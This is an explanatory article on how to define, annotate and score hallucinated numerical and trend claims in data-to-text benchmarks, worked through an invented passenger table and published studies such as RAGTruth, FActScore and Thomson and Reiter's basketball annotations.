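# Sentence-Level Hallucination Annotation for Data-to-Text Generation: Building and Scoring Benchmarks for Numerical and Trend Claims

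## Checking generated sentences against data

Data-to-text generation is the task of producing prose from structured data, such as a table, a database record or a time series. The generator, the program that writes the prose, is now usually a large language model. Its sentences are fluent, but some make claims that the data do not support, and researchers call these sentences hallucinated. Measuring how often a generator writes them, or how well a tool finds them, requires a benchmark, which is a collection of generated sentences, each stored with its data and labelled faithful or hallucinated. A sentence that copies one cell of a table is easy to label, but one that compares two numbers or describes a trend is much harder.

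Sports reporting is a long-standing use of data-to-text generation. Since March 2026, the Major League Baseball app has shown fans one-line remarks that Google's Gemini models write from the league's statistics. One test remark compared a batter's rate of swinging at the first pitch, 43.8%, with the league average of 31.9%. According to *Calling the game* (Graser and Frost, 2026), fans treat the app as the "canonical source of truth" for a game, so a wrong percentage there would look official. Other generators write weather descriptions from tables, as in *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation*, or summarise charts, as in *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023).

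In an early public failure in finance, an automated Associated Press (AP) story reported in July 2015 that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year, when in fact they had more than doubled. Business Insider's *Humans* explained that Netflix had just split its stock, so each old share became seven new ones and the price went from around $700 to about $98 without anyone losing money. Comparing $98 with the unadjusted January price, $350 or a little less, gives a fall of about the size AP reported. AP was then publishing more than 3,000 automated earnings stories a quarter. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* quoted an AP vice president who did not yet know where the error came from.

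A reader who finds one wrong figure in a generated text cannot tell which of the others are wrong, and checking them all takes most of the time that the generator saved. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, call such errors unacceptable in journalism, financial reporting and medical patient information. Their annotators found 418 errors in 21 computer-written basketball stories that averaged 289 words, and 184 of the errors were wrong numbers. Those stories came from small neural systems that are now obsolete, but numbers remain a weak point. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) examined general factual text by large language models and found relatively high hallucination rates for names and other entities, "especially for numerical entities such as numbers and dates".

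### Faithful and hallucinated sentences

The source data are the structured data that the generator receives. A sentence is faithful if every claim in it follows from the source data under the benchmark's stated rules, and hallucinated otherwise.

A generated claim is contradicted if the source data show it to be false, and unsupported if the data neither establish nor refute it. Much of the literature calls these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, respectively. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with a basketball table that lists 18 wins and 5 losses for the Houston Rockets. A generated sentence that gives the team's record as 18-4 contradicts the table. A sentence saying that Houston has won two straight games is unsupported, because the table has no data on earlier games.

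Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, puts the matter in logical terms. Write $D$ for the source data, $c$ for a claim, and $D \models c$ for "$c$ is true whenever $D$ is true". Then:

- $c$ follows from the data if $D \models c$;
- $c$ is contradicted if $D \models \neg c$;
- $c$ is unsupported if neither holds.

If the data specify only that the temperature is above 22 degrees, then "above 21 degrees" follows from them and "below 22 degrees" contradicts them. "Above 23 degrees" may well be true, but it is unsupported because the data do not settle it. Logic is enough to classify these claims because they are exact. Van Deemter asks whether "It's a warm day" follows from the same input, which cannot be determined logically until someone defines "warm."

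The logic is also hard to apply to real text. In *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language* (Calò, 2026), people who labelled data-to-text output under a logic-based scheme reached only low to modest accuracy, depending on the domain. Annotation instructions therefore tend to use plainer words. In *FreshTab* (2025), a benchmark of generated claims about tables, annotators mark a fact as "incorrect" if it contradicts the table and as "not checkable" if the table has too little information to confirm or contradict it. Two further categories cover misleading statements and other problems.

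These definitions concern whether a sentence matches its data, not whether it is true. If AP's software did read a share price that hadn't been adjusted for the split, the Netflix sentence was faithful to its input but false.

### The passenger example

The following invented figures give monthly passengers, in thousands, at two stations.

| Station | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug |
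|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | 126 | 131 | 128 | 140 | 147 | 151 | 149 |
| South | 98 | 97 | 101 | 95 | 96 | 94 | 92 | 93 |

Suppose a generator receives this table and writes six sentences about it.

| No. | Generated sentence | Check against the table | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North carried 149,000 passengers in August. | The August cell reads 149. | Faithful |
| 2 | North's traffic rose 24% from January to August. | (149 − 120) / 120 = 24.2%, which rounds to 24%. | Faithful |
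| 3 | North grew steadily. | Traffic rose in five of the seven month-to-month steps and fell in April and August. | Depends on the rule for "steadily" |
| 4 | South was at its lowest in August. | The low was 92 in July; August was 93. | Hallucinated (contradicted) |
| 5 | By August North carried nearly twice as many passengers as South. | 149 / 93 = 1.60. | Hallucinated (contradicted) |
| 6 | South declined slightly because of roadworks. | Traffic fell from 98 to 93, about 5%; the table holds no causes. | Hallucinated (unsupported) |

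Sentence 2 passes even though 24 is not in the table, because 24 is a derived value, meaning that the reader can compute it from the data. A checker that only matches numbers would reject the sentence, but would accept one that put 149,000 in the wrong month.

Sentence 5 contains no digits, but "nearly twice" is a numerical claim. Twice South's August figure is 186,000, and North's figure was 37,000 below that, or 1.60 times South's. A written tolerance rule, which defines how far a statement may depart from the data, should set how close to 2 the ratio must be for "nearly twice" to pass, but no sensible rule would accept 1.60.

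Sentence 3 is hard to annotate because "steadily" is ambiguous. One annotator passes it because the station gained 29,000 monthly passengers with only two small dips. Another fails it because they take "steadily" to mean a rise every month. Both have read the table correctly, and they will keep disagreeing until the benchmark defines the word.

Sentence 6 combines a claim that the table supports with the claim that roadworks kept passengers away from South. The second claim may be true, but nothing in the source data supports it, and one unsupported claim is enough to make the whole sentence hallucinated.

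### Why word overlap misses a wrong digit

For years the easy way to evaluate generated text was to compare it with a reference, a text that a person had written from the same data. BLEU and ROUGE, the best-known measures of this kind, count the words or short word sequences that the two texts share. A common form of ROUGE-1, which *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) gives, equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts.

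Suppose the reference is sentence 1, "North carried 149,000 passengers in August," and the generated sentence is "North carried 119,000 passengers in August." If each number counts as one word, five of the six words match, and the generated sentence scores 10/12, or 0.83. The error is serious, since 119,000 is below the January figure and would turn eight months of growth into a decline. A correct sentence with different wording, "The August total for North was 149,000," shares three words with the reference and scores 6/13, or 0.46. The false sentence scores higher because the formula gives "149,000" the same weight as "in".

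Real generators make this kind of error. In *ToTTo*, a data set of Wikipedia tables with one-sentence descriptions, Parikh and Wang (2021) show a model output about the 1956 motorcycle racing season that gives eight races instead of six, while the other 22 of its 23 words match the reference. The strongest of their three baseline models scored highest on both BLEU and PARENT, a measure that compares the output with the table as well as the reference. People who checked its sentences against the tables judged 76.2% faithful, compared with 93.6% of sentences written by people.

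A newer measure, BERTScore, compares meaning instead of looking for exact matches. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a vector that reflects its context. BERTScore then pairs each fragment with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this handles paraphrase better than BLEU and ROUGE do, but BERTScore still handles numbers poorly. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared a sentence reporting a 2% revenue increase with the same sentence reporting 20%, and BERTScore gave the pair a similarity of 0.97. It also rated "4%" closer to "40%" than to "3.56%". They attribute this to BERTScore breaking numbers into fragments and matching them as symbols, which makes "4" and "40" appear similar.

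BERTScore is somewhat sensitive to the size of a numerical change, but no cut-off on such a score will separate correct figures from incorrect ones. Huang and colleagues altered the numbers in thousands of financial sentences. BERTScore rated the closest variant of a sentence above the most distant one in 92% of cases when they changed the numbers at random, and in 83% when they applied set edits such as shifting a date or adding a decimal. But an error detector has to judge many different sentences on one scale. When the comparison ran across different sentences, BERTScore ranked the smaller numerical change higher 67% of the time for random changes and 48% for set edits, where chance is 50%. A version of the underlying model with extra training on financial documents did no better.

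References are also incomplete, and a better similarity measure would not fix that. A reference contains only some of the true statements one could make about the data, so if its writer never mentioned the 24% rise, sentence 2 has nothing to match. Some references are unfaithful to the data. Parikh and Wang point out that older data sets used rough rules to pair tables with existing text, so the text often includes facts missing from the table. The labels in a hallucination benchmark therefore have to come from comparing each sentence with the source data.

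### Precision, recall and F1

A benchmark can use these labels to score a detector, which is a program or model that tries to find hallucinated sentences. For example, a detector might compare the months within each row of the passenger table. It could find rises, falls, highs and lows, but it would not do division or check claims about causes. It would flag sentence 3 because of the two dips and sentence 4 because the low was in July.

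Suppose the benchmark's rule lets "steadily" pass, so that sentences 4, 5 and 6 are the hallucinated ones. The detector then has one true positive (sentence 4), one false positive (sentence 3) and two false negatives (sentences 5 and 6, which it missed). Precision is the share of flagged sentences that really are hallucinated. Recall is the share of hallucinated sentences that the detector flagged. F1, their harmonic mean, combines the two and stays close to the lower one:

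$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{1}{3}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.40$$

Now suppose the rule requires a rise every month, so that sentence 3 is hallucinated too. The same two flags are then both correct, and precision rises to 1, recall to 2/4, and F1 to 0.67. The decision about one adverb raises F1 by 27 points without any change to the detector.

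A useless detector can also have a high F1. Under the first rule, a detector that flags all six sentences has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67, well above that of the detector that did some checking. Reports of F1 should therefore include precision and recall.

### The order of work

A single rule can change a score that much, so the rules have to be settled before labeling starts. Published studies often don't report them clearly. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò et al., 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination across several kinds of text generation. Five gave no definition of hallucination, 18 described no guidelines for the annotators, and 11 left unclear what source the annotators had checked the text against.

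A benchmark builder can avoid this by working in the following order.

1. Fix the standard. Decide whether the source data alone settle a label or whether facts about the world count too, and how to treat unsupported claims such as the roadworks.
2. Fix the unit. Sentence 6 is one bad sentence out of one, or one bad claim out of two, depending on whether annotators label sentences or single claims.
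3. Collect the source data and the generated texts.
4. Write the rules for numbers and trends, including what "nearly twice" and "steadily" require, and try them on a few texts.
5. Annotate. Several people label each text independently (Thomson and Reiter recommend three), and a set procedure turns their labels into one.
6. Score the generators by how often they hallucinate, and the detectors by precision, recall and F1.

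## Deciding what counts as an error

A benchmark builder first has to choose between a world standard, under which a sentence is wrong if it is false, and a source-data standard, under which it is wrong if the data do not support it. Most sentences get the same label under both. The labels differ when a generator states something true that it had no data for, or when it repeats a mistake in its data, as AP's software may have done with Netflix.

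### Truth in the world or support in the data

Thomson and Reiter chose the world standard. Their annotators marked untrue statements about basketball games, whether or not the generator had data on them. In one example, the generated text said that the Phoenix Suns would play their next game away against the Boston Celtics. The generator had no data on future games, so it made up the fixture. If the Suns did play in Boston next, Thomson and Reiter would count no error, even though the sentence was right "by almost sheer luck".

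In their other, less extreme example, the data record whether a team played at home but not where the game took place. A generated sentence that places a Memphis Grizzlies home game in Memphis will almost always be right, but the league stages a few games elsewhere. Under the source-data standard the sentence is always an error, whereas under the world standard it is an error only if the game took place outside Memphis.

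Thomson and Reiter believe that the world standard fits better with what users want. It also makes the work easier for annotators who know basketball, because they can rely on their own knowledge and their usual websites without checking whether each fact was in the generator's input. Generators may also differ in their inputs. Some basketball systems also read data from earlier games, so under the source-data standard the annotators would need a different display for each system.

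The main argument for the source-data standard is that a claim the data doesn't support is a guess, even if it turns out to be true. A generator that invents fixtures will get most of them wrong, and a benchmark that counts only the wrong ones as errors understates how often it invents them. The standard also matters for detectors, which usually receive only the text and the data and so can't tell which invented fixtures happen to be correct. Thomson and Reiter encountered this problem in a story that gave a Miami Heat player 37 points over two games, when he had scored 33. The automatic checker they were testing could not catch the error because it had no data on the earlier game. An annotator using the source-data standard could have marked the total as unsupported without looking anything up.

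Most researchers compare the text with its source. Schmidtová and colleagues reviewed 64 evaluations and found only seven that checked the text against outside knowledge. The source-data standard is the better default for a benchmark that scores both generators and detectors, because anyone with the table can check the labels. But a publisher who wants to know how many false statements will reach readers has good reason to prefer the world standard.

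### How far the labels move

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice matters in question answering, where a data set supplies a short reference answer to each question. Three small language models each answered the same 300 questions. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. A second person independently labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 271.

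Write $R$ for the reference answer, which plays the part of the source data, and $c$ for a claim in the generated answer. The study compares two rules:

$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \;\text{ if some claim } c \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \;\text{ if some claim } c \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and false}$$

A label of 1 means hallucinated, and "specific" covers names, dates, numbers and other details a reader can look up. Suppose the question is "What colour is a clear sky?" and the reference is "Blue". An answer that also calls the shade cerulean is hallucinated under the faithfulness rule, because the reference does not mention cerulean, but it passes under the factual rule.

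Valjakka and colleagues then had seven language models label the answers under each rule. GPT-5.4's labels changed the most between rules. Of the 300 answers written by Mistral-7B, it labelled 297 hallucinated under the faithfulness rule and 176 under the factual rule. The human annotator, applying the factual rule, had labelled 153 hallucinated. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 163 under the faithfulness rule and 157 under the factual rule, so the two models must have applied the faithfulness instruction very differently. A further test with GPT-5-mini showed that the rule itself caused the change, since more detailed decision steps under the same rule made no detectable difference.

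The effect is probably smaller in data-to-text generation, because the passenger table supports hundreds of statements, while a one-word reference supports almost nothing beyond itself. Valjakka and colleagues criticize benchmarks that are meant to measure factual correctness but label something else. They do not object to the faithfulness rule itself, and they note that it is often the right one when a text is supposed to rest on given evidence.

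They compared labels and did not rank detectors, but a small example shows that the choice of standard can reverse a ranking. Suppose that roadworks did keep passengers away from South station and that annotators accept "steadily". Sentences 4, 5 and 6 of the passenger example are then hallucinated under the source-data standard, but only 4 and 5 are under the world standard. A strict detector flags all three, and a lenient one flags only 4 and 5. The strict detector has an F1 of 1 under the source-data standard and 0.80 under the world standard, and the lenient detector's scores are the reverse.

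### RAGTruth and the problem of empty fields

A benchmark can label claims against the source data and still record which ones might be true. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for nearly 18,000 texts by six now-old language models, including GPT-4. About a third of the texts describe restaurants and nightlife businesses. For each business, the models received up to three customer reviews and a record with fields such as parking, Wi-Fi and outdoor seating, and were told to write an objective overview from this material only.

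Annotators marked the error spans, meaning the exact words that were wrong, and sorted them into four types.

| Type | In the source data | In the generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The field for reservations is "false". | The restaurant takes reservations. |
| Subtle conflict | A reviewer had trouble finding a table because the place is always crowded. | The restaurant is in a crowded area. |
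| Evident baseless information | The field for takeout is "true". | Customers can get takeout and delivery. |
| Subtle baseless information | A reviewer praises the happy hour. | Happy hour is daily from 4 to 7 pm. |

Conflict corresponds to a contradicted claim, and baseless information to an unsupported one. The line between evident and subtle is less clear. An invented delivery service counts as evident but invented opening hours do not, even though the hours are at least as specific.

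Annotators could mark a claim *implicit_true* if the data do not mention it but it may be true, such as that a restaurant takes credit cards. Such claims still count as hallucinations. Niu and colleagues reason that language models often get these details wrong, partly because their training data may be out of date. In the business descriptions, 907 of the 9,290 error spans have this mark. Someone who prefers the world standard can exclude these spans, but the result will be approximate, since the mark only means that a claim may be true.

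Another mark, *due_to_null*, concerns empty fields. For example, a generator may write that a restaurant has no Wi-Fi when the Wi-Fi field is null. The records normally express a negative as "False" or "No", so Niu and colleagues treat null as unknown and label the sentence baseless. This rule accounts for 1,642 error spans, or 17.7% of those in the business descriptions.

The treatment of null fields also changes how the generators compare. In this part of the data, GPT-4 had 354 error spans, 8% fewer than GPT-3.5's 384. But 209 of GPT-4's spans came from null fields, against 69 of GPT-3.5's. Without those spans, GPT-4 had 145 and GPT-3.5 had 315, a difference of 54%. A benchmark builder therefore has to find out what an empty cell means before anyone starts labelling. If South's August cell were blank, "South carried no passengers in August" would be unsupported, unless the documentation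 said that blanks stand for zero.

### Background knowledge, causes, opinions and predictions

Experts read data with knowledge that is not in the table. In *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation*, a generator mentioned hail in a forecast for Galicia, although the table had none. A meteorologist accepted the sentence because widespread rain can bring occasional hail. He accepted 12 of the 46 claims that an automatic checker had flagged as hallucinated. In four of those 12 cases, the forecast that a meteorologist had written from the same table also mentioned weather missing from the table.

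A builder can handle this by writing a list of permitted background facts, $K$, and requiring that a claim follow from the data and the list together:

$$D \cup K \models c$$

If the list includes the fact that the Grizzlies play their home games in Memphis, the sentence about the venue passes. The hail sentence does not pass, because the meteorologist's knowledge supports only "hail is possible" and the generator announced hail.

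The simplest rule for causal claims is to treat a cause as unsupported unless the data record it as the cause. Adding the dates of the roadworks to the passenger table would not be enough to support "because of roadworks", since the dates would show only that passenger numbers fell during the works, not that they fell because of them. The world standard, which judges a claim by whether it is actually true, is hardly easier to apply, since often nobody knows why passengers stayed away.

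**Opinions.** Researchers disagree about phrases such as "an impressive summer". Niu and colleagues classify subjective assumptions that go beyond the data as subtle baseless information. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had language models mark errors in generated texts, and treated it as a mistake when the models flagged subjective wording such as "long-lasting usage" as a factual error. One workable rule is to ignore the praise and check any fact that comes with it. Under this rule, "North's impressive growth" is acceptable because North grew, but "South's impressive growth" is an error because South shrank.

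**Predictions.** An annotator in August can't check whether "North will pass 155,000 in September" is true. Under the source-data standard, the claim is unsupported. Weather is an exception, because the source data are themselves forecasts and can support a claim like "rain on Wednesday". The Suns' next game is another exception, because the league had already scheduled it and an annotator could look it up.

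### Omissions

Suppose a generator's whole summary of the passenger table is "North's traffic rose 24% from January to August." The sentence is faithful, but the summary is poor because it omits South, which lost about 5% over the same months. The two stations together gained only 11%, so someone planning staff for both would be misled. The omission doesn't make the sentence about North a hallucination, because that sentence is true whether or not the summary mentions South. An omission also leaves no words for an annotator to mark. Kasner and colleagues point out that marking spans is poorly suited to omissions, and recommend combining it with other methods.

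Counting the table cells that a text leaves out is not a good method either, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. Each weather table in *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation* has 96 values. An automatic checker flagged an omission whenever a text did not name a kind of weather in the same words as the table. It flagged omissions in 160 of 272 texts. The meteorologist reviewed a sample, found many of the omissions acceptable, and sometimes preferred them to a full list. He also considered it correct when one text said that open skies would prevail where the table had "high clouds".

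It is better to decide in advance which facts a summary must contain. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about US company filings. Each question comes with key points that a good answer must cover, and an answer that is factually sound but lacks important information gets the label "partial". For the passenger table, the required facts might be North's growth and South's decline. The summary above would then cover one of the two, and the builder would report that figure separately from the hallucination rate.

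An omission affects the label when a sentence claims to be complete. "North's only fall was in April" is false because traffic also fell in August. "South's traffic rose in August" is a harder case because it is true (the figure went from 92,000 to 93,000) but leaves out a decline that began in the spring. Kasner and colleagues use the category "misleading" for statements that are technically true but leave out something important. Such a sentence should get its own label and not count as hallucinated, because every claim in it follows from the data.

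### Comparing the category schemes

A developer who sees only the label "hallucinated" knows that something is wrong but not what to fix, so most schemes add error categories. The four schemes below divide errors in quite different ways.

| Scheme | Categories | What a developer can learn | Where labels get mixed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson and Reiter | Incorrect number; incorrect named entity; incorrect word; context error; not checkable; other | Which kinds of words the generator gets wrong | Number and word; number and not checkable |
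| Kasner and colleagues | Contradictory; not checkable; misleading; incoherent; repetitive; other | Whether the problem is accuracy, emphasis or style | Contradictory and incoherent |
| Niu and colleagues | Evident or subtle conflict; evident or subtle baseless information; marks for possible truth and null fields | Whether the generator misreads its data or adds to them | Evident and subtle are hard to separate by definition |
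| Jiang and colleagues | 13 types in four groups: retrieval, generation, financial calculation and understanding the question. Hallucination splits into false numbers or categories, attributes, comparisons and trends | Which step of the work fails, and on which kind of claim | Wrong period overlaps with false comparison or trend |

In Thomson and Reiter's data, the two categories annotators confused most often were number and word. In 26 cases, one annotator chose one of these and the majority chose the other. "Nearly twice" in sentence 5 could divide annotators this way, because Thomson and Reiter count spelled-out numbers as numbers. More often, though, the annotator who disagreed with the majority had not marked anything, usually because they had missed the error.

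Some errors have more than one possible correction. Thomson and Reiter give the example of a sentence crediting Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds, which were really Solomon Hill's figures. An annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Their rule is to choose the annotation with the fewest errors, so the annotator marks the name. The rule does not help when the possible annotations have the same number of errors. "South was at its lowest in August" becomes true if one changes "August" to "July" or "lowest" to "second-lowest", and the category of the error depends on which word the annotator marks.

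Kasner and colleagues found that language models often identified a real problem but chose the wrong category, for example labelling a contradiction as incoherent. The models also flagged rounded figures as misleading. Human annotators miscategorised real problems too, in 17 of the 108 annotations that the researchers checked.

Fin-RATE is the only one of the four schemes with separate classes for false comparisons and false trends, which the other three spread over several categories. With separate classes, Jiang and colleagues could show that false comparisons rose by 4,834 when they moved 17 language models from questions about a single document to questions comparing companies. False trends had their highest share, 8.4%, in questions that followed one company over several years. The counts are generous, however, because three language models assigned the error types and Jiang and colleagues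 kept any type that at least one of them had named. The classes also overlap. One answer gave the correct figures of 70% and 65% but swapped their years, and the researchers describe it as both a wrong period and a false comparison. Finer schemes exist, such as the ten error types in ChartInsighter, a benchmark for chart summaries.

Much of the confusion comes from mixing two kinds of label in one list. "Not checkable" describes how a claim relates to the data, while "incorrect number" describes the kind of claim. An invented number fits both, and Thomson and Reiter's annotators disagreed eight times about which of the two to use. A builder can avoid this by recording the two kinds of label in separate fields. Sentence 4 is then labelled "contradicted" and "trend", sentence 5 "contradicted" and "comparison", and the second half of sentence 6 "unsupported" and "cause".

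### A decision list

Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that every evaluation state what annotators check the text against, whether unverifiable claims count as errors, and how fine-grained the categories are. The rules below state all three for a benchmark that uses the source-data standard. Builders can copy them into their annotation guidelines and change any that don't suit their data.

1. **Standard.** Check every claim against the source data. If a claim contradicts the data or goes beyond them, the sentence is hallucinated.
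2. **True but unsupported claims.** Label them hallucinated and add a mark, "possibly true". Use "confirmed true" only after looking the claim up, and record where.
3. **Mistakes in the data.** If the data are wrong, label the sentence by the data and report the mistake separately.
4. **Background facts.** Accept only those on a written list. Add to the list during the trial round, then close it.
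5. **Empty fields.** Treat them as unknown unless the documentation gives another meaning. Mark the errors that they cause.
6. **Causes.** Treat a cause as unsupported unless the data state it.
7. **Opinions.** Ignore praise and blame, but check any fact that the phrase takes for granted.
8. **Predictions.** Treat them as unsupported unless the source data contain the forecast.
9. **Omissions.** Do not label a sentence hallucinated for what it leaves out. Score the whole text against a list of required facts.
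10. **Misleading sentences.** If every claim follows from the data but the sentence gives a false impression, label it "misleading" and count it separately.
11. **Categories.** Record the relation to the data (contradicted or unsupported) in one field and the kind of claim (number, comparison, trend, name, cause or other) in another.
12. **Several possible corrections.** Choose the one that changes the fewest claims. If there is a tie, keep the subject of the sentence and correct what it says about the subject.

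## Labelling sentences, phrases or single claims

Once the rules for errors are fixed, a builder has to decide whether annotators will label whole sentences, the words that are wrong, or single claims, meaning the smallest parts of a sentence that can be true or false by themselves. The choice matters for sentence 6 of the passenger example, "South declined slightly because of roadworks," because the table supports the decline but not the cause.

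| Unit | What the annotator does | Record for sentence 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Gives the sentence one label | Hallucinated |
| Error span | Marks the wrong words and picks a category | "because of roadworks" (words 4 to 6): unsupported, cause |
| Single claim | Splits the sentence into claims and labels each | "South declined slightly": faithful. "Roadworks caused the decline": unsupported |

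A sentence label is enough to calculate a hallucination rate or to score a detector that flags sentences, but it doesn't show how much of the sentence is wrong. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split biographies by an early version of ChatGPT into single claims and counted an average of 4.4 per sentence. In 40% of the sentences, some claims had support and others did not. Other researchers had added a "partial support" label for such cases, but Min and colleagues point out that its definition may be subjective and annotators may disagree about it. The strict rule, under which one bad claim makes the sentence hallucinated, avoids that problem, but it gives sentence 6 the same label as a sentence with nothing right in it.

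Error spans show a developer where the problem is. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a table about the cyclist Kian Emadi and the Wikipedia sentence paired with it. The sentence includes his birth date and nationality, which are not in the table, so those two phrases are unsupported, but the rest of the sentence is correct. A typical span record, such as the one Kasner and colleagues use, has a start, an end, a category and sometimes a reason. It doesn't include the correct claims, so three spans in a text could mean three errors among ten claims or among forty.

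The edges of a span are also partly arbitrary. In *MUCH*, a benchmark of short factual answers, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) discuss a wrong price of $1,699, which a language model writes as four pieces: the dollar sign, "1", the comma and "699". A correct price could contain the same dollar sign and comma, so it is unclear whether they are part of the error. Human annotators also disagree about where a span starts and ends. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) compared 6,280 pairs of differing annotations of the same answers. In 22% of the pairs, both people had marked the same number of spans, and one person's spans lay inside the other's. A workable guideline is to mark the shortest run of whole words that could be replaced or removed to make the sentence faithful, including any currency sign or unit.

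Labels on single claims give an error rate per claim, but the rate depends on how annotators split the sentence. In the table above, sentence 6 has one bad claim out of two. That becomes one out of three if "slightly" counts as a separate claim, and two out of four if the existence of the roadworks counts too. Min and colleagues had a language model do the first split, and their annotators then split its claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

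Dentan and colleagues split by fixed rules instead, starting a new claim at punctuation marks and at common words such as "because" and "to". Their program would correctly cut sentence 6 before "because". But it would also make "to August" in sentence 2 a separate claim, although the 24% rise can't be checked without that month. The advantage of the rules is that every claim is a piece of the original text. When an earlier project had a language model write out the claims, about 5% of them could not be matched to the words they came from.

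### From spans to sentences

A benchmark with error spans can produce sentence labels automatically: a sentence is hallucinated if any marked span overlaps it. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, which combines six collections of texts with human-marked spans, write the rule as a formula. Let $S$ be the set of marked spans and $u_j$ the $j$-th sentence. Then

$$z_j = \mathbb{I}\left[\exists s \in S : u_j \text{ overlaps with } s\right]$$

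where $z_j$ is 1 for a hallucinated sentence and 0 for a faithful one. If "steadily" passes, the annotators mark words in sentences 4, 5 and 6 of the passenger example, and the formula gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1.

Sentence labels cannot be converted into span labels. Sentence 6 has six words, which gives 21 possible unbroken spans, and the label "hallucinated" does not show which of them is wrong. A builder who collects only sentence labels and later wants spans has to have the text annotated again. For the same reason, Huang and Lane use only sentence-level scores for detectors that flag whole sentences.

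Kasner and colleagues' annotators also mark repetitive and incoherent phrases. A builder has to remove those spans before applying the formula, or a faithful sentence that repeats a fact will be labelled as hallucinated. A span that runs one word past a full stop will also flag the next sentence, so the annotation tool should not let spans cross sentence boundaries.

Sentence labels also remove most disagreements about span edges, since an annotator who marks "Boston Celtics" and one who marks "the Boston Celtics" would label the same sentence. Scores based on different units are therefore hard to compare. Belikova and Rykov scored the same prediction against character, word, entity and sentence annotations, using the usual measure for each, and got results ranging from 0.27 to 1.00.

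### Splitting the text into sentences

Sentence labels depend on where each sentence starts and ends, and programs that split text into sentences often get this wrong. A program that splits at every full stop turns "North's traffic rose 24.2% from January to August" into "North's traffic rose 24" and "2% from January to August". The original sentence is faithful, but the second fragment appears to contain a false figure.

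Splitting text only at full stops followed by a space keeps decimals intact, but it can still break a sentence after an abbreviation. In *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) had to stop their software from splitting the name of the basketball player C.J. Miles. The program by Dentan and colleagues starts a new claim after any word that ends in a full stop, so it would separate "C.J." from "Miles".

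Lists tend to cause the opposite error. If the items have no full stops, a program may join six of them into one sentence. One wrong figure then makes the share of hallucinated sentences 100%, instead of about 17%. A generated table has no sentences, and a single row of monthly figures for North would contain eight claims.

Thomson and colleagues fixed the split before annotation. Common language-processing tools often divide the same text into different words, so they settled the word and sentence boundaries first and stored each error with its document, sentence and word numbers. The annotators themselves worked on normally formatted text. A builder can do the same in four steps:

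1. Run one splitting program over all the texts. Check by hand any piece that is under three words, starts with a digit or a small letter, or is unusually long.
2. Treat each list item as a sentence, and have annotators read it together with the line that introduces the list.
3. Leave generated tables out, or label them row by row and report them separately.
4. Number the sentences, store their first and last characters, and change nothing after annotation begins. Anyone who tests a detector should receive the same split.

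### Counting the errors in a sentence

Thomson and Reiter count the fewest corrections that would fix a sentence, so a sentence that gives Lou Williams another player's points and rebounds has one error, the name. The automatic checker they tested usually reported several wrong numbers in such cases, and they had to match its output to the annotations by hand.

The rule is harder to follow when a sentence has many errors. Thomson and colleagues describe a generated sentence about a game between the Toronto Raptors and the Miami Heat, in which a "Dwyane Dragic" was the only other Raptor to score at least ten points. One annotator took this to be Goran Dragić, who played for the Heat, and marked seven errors. Another took it to be Lou Williams of the Raptors and marked nine. The rule favours the version with seven errors, although the version with nine changes fewer characters. To find the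 smallest set of corrections, an annotator has to try several readings of the sentence, which is demanding.

Other disagreements are about whether to count one error or two. Under Thomson and Reiter's guidelines, "Boston won the rebounding battle 30-20" contains two errors if both numbers are wrong, but annotators often marked only one. They also disagreed about how many errors to count when a text said a player "led the bench" but he had played badly and had not been on the bench.

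Labelling whole sentences removes all of these disagreements, because the sentence is hallucinated however its errors are counted. It also makes nonsensical text easier to annotate. One generated sentence gave the Phoenix Suns a "118-0 record" in a playoff series, although the game was not a playoff game. Annotators struggled to mark specific errors in it, but labelling the whole sentence would be easy.

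The formula can miss an error that carries over from one sentence to the next. Thomson and Reiter discuss a sentence saying that the Bucks were ahead for most of the game, "as they led by double-digits", where the team should be the Lakers. They ask whether "they" is a second error. The answer doesn't affect the sentence label, because both words are in the same sentence. But suppose a generator writes, "South's traffic rose 24% from January to August. It carried 149,000 passengers in August." Changing "South" to "North" corrects both sentences, so under the rule of fewest corrections there is one error, and the second sentence has no marked span. The formula would label the second sentence faithful, even though, as written, it means that South carried 149,000 passengers.

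The simplest solution is to mark "It" as an *inherited* error. The second sentence then counts as hallucinated, but the builder leaves the span out when counting errors. Min and colleagues also treat dependent claims separately. When their annotators found no support for a performer's appearance in a show, they labelled the further claim that the show was a television series "irrelevant", though that claim still lowers the generator's score.

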